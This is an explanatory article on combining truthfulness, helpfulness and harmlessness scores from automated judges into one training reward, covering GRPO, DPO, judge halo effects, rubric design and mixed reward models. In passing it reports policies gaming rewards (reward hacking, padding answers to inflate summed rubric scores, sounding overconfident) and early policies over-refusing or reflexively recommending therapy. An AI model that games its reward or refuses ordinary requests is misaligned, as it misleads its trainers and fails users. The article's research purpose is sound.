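# Multi-Objective Reward Design for Language Models Trained with Automated Judges

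## How several judged qualities become one training signal

Multi-objective reward design means scoring a language model's answers on several qualities, usually truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness, and using those scores to train the model. It is part of post-training, which follows a first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. That first stage reinforces every token equally, good or bad. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that a model trained only this way cannot distinguish the outputs people prefer from the ones they don't.

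Post-training teaches a language model to prefer some answers over others. Human raters can pick the better answer, but their time is expensive, so developers now often use an *automated judge*, a language model prompted or trained to score or compare another model's answers. A judge can score five qualities almost as easily as one, but the five scores are hard to use because the standard training methods accept only a single number.

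### From an answer to an update

The model being trained is called the *policy*. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible reply, and each reply it gives is a sample from that distribution. Training moves probability from some replies to others.

The judge reads the prompt and an answer, usually with a *rubric* (a written list of criteria), and returns a score, or it reads two answers and picks one. A score that covers a single quality and is kept separate from other scores is a *reward channel*. Running a large judge on every answer in a long training run is expensive, so designers often collect a batch of verdicts once and fit a *reward model* to them to predict scores for new answers.

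Wang and colleagues write the update of the main post-training methods in one common form. For each token, the update multiplies the change in parameters that would make the token more likely by a number called the gradient coefficient. When the model simply imitates good examples, the coefficient is always 1. When developers sample answers and have the model imitate only the correct ones, it is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Reinforcement learning also allows negative values, which make an answer less likely. Scores for several qualities therefore have to be combined into one number for each token before they can change the policy's parameters.

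Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) fills the slot by comparison. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers, 64 of them in that work, and a reward model scores each one. The *advantage* of an answer is then

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four answers to a prompt score 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the first answer less likely and the last more likely, without pushing the middle two in either direction. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, even tokens that did not affect the score. To prevent abrupt changes in the policy, a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages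 drift from a reference copy of the model.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage is purely relative. Adding ten points to every reward in the group, or doubling every reward, leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO will also reinforce the best answer in a group of four even if all four are bad.

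Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took a different route and did away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. Their method, DPO, trains on *preference pairs*: two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For any answer y, let

m(y) = log (probability of y under the policy ÷ probability of y under the reference model)

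so that m(y) measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β × [m(chosen) − m(rejected)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how tightly the method holds the policy to the reference. At the start the policy and the reference are the same model, both m values are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The only way to lower it is to widen the gap between the two answers. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the largest weight.

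Rafailov and colleagues show that β × m(y) acts as a reward. DPO therefore optimizes the same objective as fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning against it, provided that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards (the Bradley–Terry assumption). However, DPO discards the margin by which the chosen answer won in each pair, so narrow and wide wins enter the loss in exactly the same form.

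### The chain in a real system

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with nearly all of these parts. To build a helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek's researchers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. The researchers averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. They also matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset to limit length bias. The resulting dataset had 66,000 pairs. For safety, they trained a second reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". GRPO then updated the policy using the outputs of both models and rule-based rewards for correct mathematics and code.

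The helpfulness reward model evaluated only the final summary, while the safety reward model evaluated the reasoning as well. Each general query belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and earned only that set's reward, so the reward never balanced an answer's helpfulness against its safety. The two objectives instead interacted in the policy, because prompts from both sets updated the same parameters.

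DeepSeek added one reward directly to the total, for keeping the reasoning in the target language. This reduced performance slightly, but the researchers accepted the loss because it made the output more readable. They used the learned preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because they found that longer use could lead to *reward hacking*, where the policy raises its score without giving better answers.

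### What the channels measure

*Truthfulness* means that what the model says is correct. *Honesty* means that the model says what it believes and admits doubt. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by how one would check them, comparing the statement with the world for truthfulness and with the model's belief for honesty. A model that believes a common myth and repeats it is honest but not truthful.

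Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the target, partly because it doesn't require settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worry that if a false statement earns a reward and the only check is for honesty, training will favour a system that comes to believe the falsehood.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset that scores honesty separately from accuracy. Among the models tested, larger ones were more accurate but no more honest, and most of the leading models of the time did well on truthfulness benchmarks yet showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. Labelling a judge's score "honesty" can therefore be misleading. A judge that reads only the answer can check the claims against evidence and see whether the wording admits doubt, but it can't tell what the policy believes.

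*Helpfulness* and *harmlessness* belong to the best-known grouping of these qualities. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) proposed that an aligned assistant is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task, asks for missing details and redirects an ill-informed request. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content, refuses to assist in dangerous acts, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. An honest one gives accurate information and is calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

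Askell and colleagues argued that honesty reduces to helpfulness and harmlessness, since people value it either for its own sake or for its effects. They listed it separately because it seemed "important and distinct enough to warrant particular attention". They also considered a fourth H, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and follows instructions as intended. A designer can therefore choose a different number of channels, depending on which qualities seem to deserve separate attention.

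They also expected helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to conflict. The conflict can arise with a single user, as when an honest answer hurts, or between people, as when one person wants help building a bomb to use on others. The triad has stayed in use despite this. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts it among the most prominent and influential frameworks for assistants, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses it in the prompt for an automated grader, which reads a model's stated goals and returns one label for all three qualities.

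### Where the channels come together

An ordinary GRPO update needs one number per answer, and an ordinary DPO update needs one winner per pair. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this limitation structural because a single reward cannot represent correctness, safety and user preference at once unless they are reduced to a weighted sum, whose parts may then conflict. A designer has six options for combining these qualities (also called scalarization), which include using methods other than a weighted sum and combining them somewhere other than in the reward.

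- The judge's verdict. The judge sees all the criteria and returns one overall score or one winner. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this implicit aggregation, and its attraction is that nobody has to tune weights. Human raters can do the same thing: Askell and colleagues typically asked users to pick the most helpful and honest response, which folds two qualities into one click.
- The reward model. Judgments about different qualities go into one training set, and the model's single output blends them. The proportions depend on the data, whether or not anyone chose them. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, also describes reward models with a separate output for each quality, which put the merger off until later.
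- The reward formula. The scores arrive separately and a fixed rule turns them into one reward, by adding, multiplying or applying thresholds. In the standard version for rubrics, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the judge marks each criterion 0 or 1 and the reward is the normalized weighted sum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes the usual GRPO practice in the same way: sum first, then compute the advantage.
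- The advantage. Each channel gets its own group mean and standard deviation, and the designer adds the resulting advantages. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules, does this with a default weight of 1 per channel and then rescales the total across the whole batch. The order of operations matters here, because dividing each channel by its own spread changes how much it counts.
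- The choice of data. The separate scores decide which answer in a pair is the chosen one, or which examples enter training at all. DPO then receives the outcome and none of the scores behind it. DeepSeek's sorting of queries into helpfulness and safety sets also belongs here.
- Nowhere. One channel trains one output of the model, such as the answer, while another channel trains a different output, such as a separate statement of confidence. Or each channel trains a policy of its own. In a method called Rewarded Soups, as Paunova describes it, a developer trains one policy per objective and averages their parameters afterwards, in whatever proportions a particular use calls for.

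Merging qualities early is cheap but loses information, because a designer who asked only for an overall score cannot tell afterwards whether an answer lost points for being false or for being useless. Merging late keeps the scores separate for longer but costs more. Paunova puts the cost of labels for each quality at roughly two to three times that of overall preferences.

The choice of rule for combining scores matters even when the scores are accurate. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that even when a judge correctly separates satisfied from unsatisfied criteria, the score gap between the two can be wider for some criteria than for others, so criteria with equal weights contribute unequal amounts. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when one objective is supposed to come first, adding up the advantages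 can reverse the order that this objective alone would give.

### A worked case: the migraine question

In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether a supplement cures migraine and how much of it to take. The policy produces four answers, and a judge scores each from 0 to 1 on three channels, where higher is better on all three.

| Answer | What it does | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
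|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Persuasive, but makes a false claim | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | Mostly accurate and fairly useful | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | Refuses to answer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D | Full and accurate, but gives a dangerous dose | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The refusal earns full marks for truthfulness because it contains no false claims, and for harmlessness because it contains nothing the user could misuse. D can be both accurate and dangerous, for example if it correctly reports a dose that doctors used under supervision but that nobody should take at home. There is no honesty column because the judge receives only the text.

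One answer *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every channel and better on at least one, and any sensible rule for combining the scores then ranks it higher. None of the four answers here dominates another. D nearly dominates A, with higher truthfulness and equal helpfulness, but scores far lower on harmlessness. In every other pair, too, each answer beats the other on at least one channel. Which answer a training run should reinforce therefore depends on the rule for combining the scores, and different rules pick different answers.

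## Setting up the judges: one verdict or one score per quality

The three columns of scores in the migraine example are useful only if the judge can tell the three qualities apart, and often it can't, or can do so only partly. How well it separates them depends partly on how the designer asks for the scores, and the designer can test this before training starts.

### Three ways to ask

The simplest set-up is to ask the judge for one overall verdict. This takes only one call, but the judge weighs the qualities by an unstated rule, which can be odd. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's answers in several ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge each version against a baseline model. Changing one important fact in each answer cut the model's score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic, under instructions to leave the facts alone, cut it by 96%.

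In a second set-up, the judge scores every criterion in a single call. It processes the answer only once, so the separate scores cost little extra. The risk is a *halo effect*, in which the judge's overall assessment of the answer influences its scores on separate qualities. For example, an answer may get a high score for truthfulness simply because it is fluent and friendly.

The third set-up makes one call per criterion. The judge can't carry a score over from one criterion to the next, but it still reads the whole answer and can form a general impression. Scoring four migraine answers on three qualities takes 12 calls instead of 4, but the cost less than triples. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three fast, low-priced judges both ways on seven public benchmarks. Separate calls required about five times as many requests but cost only 1.2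 to 1.8 times as much.

It's less clear that the extra calls improve accuracy. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the two ways of asking gave different verdicts 12% to 24% of the time, depending on the judge. Rerunning identical requests changed 7% to 14% of verdicts, so noise explains much, but not all, of the difference. The two sets of runs were also eight days apart, and a model update in between could have contributed. Accuracy against human labels differed significantly in only four of 27 combinations of judge and dataset.

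In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, separate calls did worse than a joint call when twelve judges had to give a rationale with each verdict. They scored 3.0 points lower on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each type of verdict equally. Without rationales, the gap was 0.2 points. Truthfulness scores fell most when judges had to give rationales in separate calls, dropping 4.6 points compared with 1.7 for safety. Three weak judges that often returned unusable verdicts account for part of the gap, because writing rationales in a joint call raised their scores by 7 points. Six of the other nine judges got worse when they wrote rationales in a joint call. A designer who wants separate calls should probably try them without rationales first.

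### Wording the criteria

Some of the overlap between scores comes from the criteria themselves. In another prompt, Feuer and colleagues gave the judge five criteria and told it not to mix them, but their definition of correctness included following "all instructions in the prompt, including style, formatting, and role-playing instructions". A judge that followed this definition would mark down a badly styled answer for correctness as well as style.

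*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail, including having a criterion that bundles several requirements. Automatic checks can miss this fault. When the researchers deliberately merged criteria, one of their quality measures went up because each merged criterion looked more relevant to the task.

Truthfulness and helpfulness are easy to bundle by accident. These sample criteria, constructed for illustration, show the problem and one way round it.

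| Channel | Wording that overlaps | Wording that separates |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The answer gives the user accurate and complete information. | Check each factual claim against the reference. Lower the score for false or unsupported claims. Do not lower it for anything the answer leaves out. |
| Helpfulness | The answer is reliable and useful. | Assume that every claim in the answer is true. How much of what the user asked for does it provide? Do not check the facts. |

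With the overlapping wording, migraine answer A loses marks on both channels for the same false claim, and answer C, the refusal, loses marks on both for leaving everything out. The separating wording produces the scores in the migraine table.

The new helpfulness score only makes sense alongside a truthfulness score, since a persuasive falsehood gets 0.9 for helpfulness. A designer who later drops the truthfulness score has to go back to the ordinary meaning of "helpful".

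Other qualities are harder to define. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared several judges across languages. The judges agreed fairly well on features visible in the text, such as whether an answer to a question about violence was a refusal, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. For a quality this vague, it may help to ask judges about observable parts of it instead.

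### Why correlated scores don't prove halo

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether their five scores measured five separate qualities. They collected 12,000 judgments from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among the scores. A *loading* measures how closely a score follows one of these variables.

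| Criterion | "Quality" | "Accuracy" | "Brevity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

Correctness, completeness and style all load heavily on the first factor, so a designer who asked this judge for those three scores mostly got one general score three times, plus some separate information about correctness. Safety barely loads on any factor. The judge may have scored it independently, or few of the prompts may have raised a safety issue, which would explain why most of the models got nearly identical safety scores.

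Good answers are often good in several ways, so the first factor may not be a halo effect. A stronger model, for example, tends to write answers that are both more accurate and more complete, and even a perfect judge would give correlated scores for those two qualities.

In the migraine example, the correlation between truthfulness and helpfulness depends heavily on which answers are in the batch, even if the judge scores every answer exactly right. The correlation is −0.61 across the four answers in the table because they include a persuasive falsehood and a truthful refusal. If we replace those two with an excellent answer (1.0 for truthfulness, 0.9 for helpfulness) and a muddled, wrong one (0.2 for both), the correlation rises to +0.99.

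*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) found the same problem with a standard statistic for how consistent the items on a test are with one another. The statistic was 0.522 for the verdicts of a judge that made mistakes and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. When Zhu ran simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

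A better measure of halo first removes the correlation that real quality explains. Sunkavalli (2026) did this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of 12 judges on 2,377 student essays, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before the data came in. Sunkavalli fitted a model that accounts for essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty, then measured how strongly the residuals of each judge's sub-scores were correlated. On the Portuguese essays, the raw correlations between a judge's sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, while the residual correlation averaged 0.26.

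The audit then compared judges with trained human raters, and the result reversed. In the planned comparison the judges looked worse, at 0.26 against 0.15 for the humans. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays on one rubric and the humans had scored English essays on another. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the humans, the order flipped:

| English essay set | Median judge | Two human raters |
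|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved, which seems right. The second comparison came after the first result was known, and the human figures varied a lot with the method. The same raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model covered only humans.

The audit's most useful result for a designer is that scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheap judges. The halo fell for five of the six. This test was not part of the original plan. The result is consistent with the weak accuracy results above, because a judge can score two qualities independently and still get both wrong.

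### Testing with pairs that differ in one quality

An experiment can settle what correlations can't. Take an answer, change one quality while leaving the rest alone, and see which scores move.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge of a single criterion has to keep its verdict when an edit doesn't matter for that criterion (*invariance*) and change it when a small edit does matter (*sensitivity*). Neither number means much alone, because a judge that always returns the same verdict has perfect invariance, and one that flips after every edit has perfect sensitivity.

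One study tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and had people decide which edits were relevant to that judgement. With each judge's cut-off set so that invariance was at least 0.90, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The relevant edits were subtle, so a judge would probably do better on a plain factual error. Judges were better at detecting that a claim now covered more cases, such as "all basins" instead of "this basin", than that it had become more confident. A policy could therefore learn to sound surer than it should without losing many points on a truthfulness channel.

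With several channels, each edit tests all of them. An edit that makes a claim false should lower the truthfulness score and leave the helpfulness score unchanged. The figures below are made up to illustrate such a test on answers to medical questions like the migraine one. They give the number of pairs, out of 100, in which each score changed by more than 0.1.

| Edit | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
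|---|---|---|---|
| A true claim becomes false | 82 | 58 | 6 |
| A useful detail disappears | 7 | 79 | 4 |
| A dangerous dose, accurately reported, replaces a safe one | 11 | 9 | 88 |
| Only the phrasing changes | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The truthfulness and harmlessness scores look sound here. The helpfulness score responds to its own edits but also changes in 58 pairs that differ only in truthfulness. Any sum of the scores would therefore penalize a falsehood twice, which is a reason to reword the helpfulness criterion. If the truthfulness and helpfulness scores had both changed on both of the first two edits, the judge would be giving two scores for the same quality.

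People have to check the edits, because an edit can easily change two qualities by accident. For example, a false claim can make an answer more dangerous as well as less true, so comparing it with the original can't separate truthfulness from harmlessness.

### Adding up criteria or letting the judge weigh them

One channel may have a dozen or more criteria that must be combined into one score. The designer can add up separate verdicts on each criterion, or show the judge the whole list and ask for a single rating.

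In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues compared a sum of separate verdicts with a single holistic score while training the small model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. For the sum, the judge checked each criterion separately, and a satisfied criterion earned 1.0 if it was essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 if it concerned avoiding a known pitfall. For the holistic score, the judge saw the same kind of rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The holistic version did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. The researchers found the sum easier to interpret and control but brittle. The two versions also differed in the number of judge calls and the rating scale, so the comparison doesn't show that adding up the verdicts caused the worse result.

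A September 2026 follow-up, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, kept the criteria word for word and ran more controls. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage (the score on detailed criteria like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on physicians' criteria never used in training).

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
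| Trained on summed verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on one holistic score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The holistic score did better on both measures, though both trained models scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness. Making the answers 42% shorter or changing the weights did not fix the problems caused by summing the separate scores.

The paper's explanation is that a sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. Getting an urgent referral right takes clinical reasoning, while a reminder to drink water takes almost no effort. The researchers checked this on the model's answers before training. Naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model that follows this incentive pads its answers. When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained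 on the sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

Using a holistic score doesn't always recover what is lost by summing separate scores. In science, where the criteria require real derivations, it recovered at most 3.2 points of an 11-point loss. In writing, summing the scores caused no loss, and appropriateness rose by 16 points.

The formula for adding up the points also affects the score, especially for refusals. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a correct dose and 3 for advice to see a doctor, and has a weight of −4 for recommending an unsafe dose. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for avoiding a bad property, so a bare refusal gets 4/12, or 0.33. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts points only when the bad property appears, so the same refusal gets 0.

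Weights can also be wrong from the start. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 rubrics written by experts gave more weight to the criteria that a panel of simulated experts rated less essential.

These experiments concern the many small criteria behind a single reward, so they are not a reason to combine truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness into one verdict. A designer can keep these channels separate and still give each one a holistic score, by making one judge call per channel with that channel's criteria in the prompt.

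### How judge design shifts leniency

Two judges can be equally accurate but make opposite mistakes, one accepting wrong answers and the other rejecting correct ones. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs on 600 answers to hard exam questions, giving the judge the correct answer each time. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and prompt detail barely changed it. But *leniency*, which they define as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer, was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Switching to another model changed leniency by as much as 56.1 percentage points. Lowering the judge's reasoning effort made no real difference.

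These are shares of a small number of errors. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 mistakes on 600 answers, so the detailed prompt cuts the wrongly accepted answers from roughly 17 to 11. That difference hardly matters in a one-off evaluation, but it matters more in training because a policy can learn to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

Judges that give graded scores differ in severity as well. In Sunkavalli's audit, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores. GRPO cancels a constant offset like this unless the designer uses a fixed pass mark or mixes scores from two judges. A new version of the same model counts as another judge, because moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the essay scores by 133 points.

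The rating scale also affects the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because zero looks like "neutral" rather than the middle of the range. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem.

### Accepting or merging a channel

A designer can put these results together into a test that each proposed channel has to pass before training.

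1. Fix the judge. Record the model version, the prompt, the scale and the number of calls, and treat a change to any of them as a new judge.
2. Have people label a sample of answers on this quality alone. Count how often the judge accepts a bad answer and how often it rejects a good one, separately for each criterion. Zhu's judge was wrong on only 4.7% of verdicts, but it accepted 10.4% of the missing items and rejected just 0.1% of those present. Five of its 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines could fix a lot.
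3. Don't use agreement with a second judge as a substitute for labels. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.
4. Run the edited pairs, including some where only the phrasing changes. Choose the cut-offs before looking at the results.
5. If a score moves when it shouldn't, reword the criterion first. If that fails, give it a call of its own, and run the pairs again.
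6. Accept the channel if it responds to its own edits and mostly ignores the others. If two channels still move together whichever quality changes, merge them and give the result an honest name, such as "general quality". If a channel doesn't respond even to its own edits, drop it and find another way to check that quality.
7. Look at how often the qualities come apart in the training data. In HelpSteer2, a public set of human ratings, correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94. Two channels built to match those labels would be near copies, and adding them would count the same thing twice. The designer can merge them or collect answers on which they differ, such as persuasive falsehoods and truthful refusals.
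8. Keep a fixed set of answers and score it again whenever the judge may have changed. In Sunkavalli's audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes reliably, and the smallest change needed about 100.

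## Training reward models: one mixed model or separate ones

Once the channels have passed their tests, the designer can fit a reward model to the judge's verdicts. Developers build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token prediction layer with a small layer that outputs a score. They can train one model on truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness together, a separate model for each quality, or a shared model with a separate output for each.

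### Learning from pairs and from ratings

When the data are preference pairs, the reward model usually trains on the *Bradley–Terry loss*:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The formula is the DPO loss with r, the score the model gives an answer, in place of β × m(y). Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the predicted chance that the chosen answer is preferred is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, that chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's in both cases, but the gradient with respect to the gap is almost three times as large in the second.

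Only the difference between a reward model's scores matters, so a score of 1.5 means little by itself. Scores from two models trained on different qualities also have no common zero point or unit.

When the data are ratings, the model learns by regression, minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the rating. If the judge gave migraine answer B 0.7 for truthfulness and the model predicts 0.5, the loss is 0.04. Ratings preserve how much better one answer is than another, while pairs record only which one won. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained their reward model on ratings for this reason in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. But regression also teaches the reward model how severe the judge is, which cancels out in a pair if the same judge scored both answers.

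### What pooling does to the labels

If a designer collects pairs of answers for each quality and trains one model on all of them, the data record which answer won but not which quality decided it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information *hidden context*. They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, the model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the others. Regression on pooled ratings instead converges to the average rating.

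The two rules can disagree. This table applies them to the four migraine answers, assuming that the higher score always wins and that a tie counts as half a win.

| Answer | Share of comparisons won, equal numbers of each kind of pair | Share won, half the pairs about helpfulness | Average rating, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (persuasive, false) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| B (mostly accurate) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
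| C (refusal) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| D (dangerous dose) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the refusal ranks first. If half the pairs are about helpfulness, the persuasive falsehood and the dangerous dose tie for first, so the ranking depends on the size of each data set. Answer B comes last in both cases, even though its average rating is as good as A's, because it ranks third on every channel and the pairs don't record how narrowly it lost.

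Real data are often easier to learn from than this, because the prompt can indicate which quality matters. If all the harmlessness pairs come from dangerous requests and all the helpfulness pairs from ordinary ones, a model can learn to recognize the kind of request and score the answer accordingly. The migraine question is harder because all three qualities matter for the same prompt.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the labels conflict, so a designer can mark down answers that have one. In their experiments, this sharply reduced how often the reward model favoured answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. However, a designer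 can't tell from the range which quality caused the conflict, as they could with a separate output for each quality.

### Bai and colleagues on mixtures

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic experiment on mixing objectives in one reward model. Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to a language model and compare two replies at each turn. In some conversations the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which then served as the rejected one.

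The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data couldn't explain the differences. Models trained on only one quality scored far below the 50% expected by chance on the other. Those trained only on helpfulness got most harmlessness comparisons wrong because the reply that complies with a harmful request looks like the more helpful one.

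Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data learned both objectives, and the larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the data. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, even the 52-billion-parameter model confidently got three comparisons wrong, all of them failures of honesty. In the worst case, it strongly favoured a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections over a reply that admitted not knowing. The workers' instructions had treated honesty as part of helpfulness, so the data had no separate label for it. In the migraine example, a model with the same weakness would favour answer A.

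The harmlessness data caused a different problem when the researchers trained policies. Because the workers had picked the worse reply, the data showed what to avoid but gave few examples of a very good answer to a dangerous request, and a policy could score well just by refusing. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and the researchers partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A separate harmlessness model trained on the same labels would have had the same gap.

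### Interference inside small mixed models

Bai and colleagues' data set, HH-RLHF, is still widely used. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) counted more than 500 public reward models trained on it. They also trained 54 reward models from six small language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each language model on helpfulness data only, harmlessness data only, and a mix of the two, using three random seeds for each version. The figures below are percentages of test items on which the reward model ranked the right reply first, averaged over the models.

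| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Refuse offensive requests | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| Refuse unsafe requests (XSTest) | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Answer safe requests that look unsafe (XSTest) | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Prefer the better ordinary reply (AlpacaEval Hard) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| Reject a polished reply that misses the instruction (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |

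The mixed models kept the simpler behaviors, such as refusing offensive requests, but lost much of the rest. Tanwar and Atanasova found that, on average, the mixed models got right 57% of the helpfulness test items and 62% of the harmlessness test items that at least one single-quality model got right.

That standard is demanding because it counts whichever specialist is right. A designer would still need a way to know which one to trust on a given prompt. On the two XSTest rows, each specialist averages about 52%, because it nearly always refuses or nearly always complies, while the mixed model averages 75%. A mixed model is therefore a poor substitute for two specialists used well, but a much better reward than either specialist alone.

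To look for the cause inside the models, the researchers switched off the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each quality's data. The harmlessness-only models lost 12 points on harmlessness tests and improved slightly on helpfulness. The helpfulness-only models lost 7 points on helpfulness and gained about 5 on harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons promote one quality and suppress the other. Some of the improvement may simply reflect damage to the model, since almost any serious damage will move a model that gets 6% of items right towards 50%.

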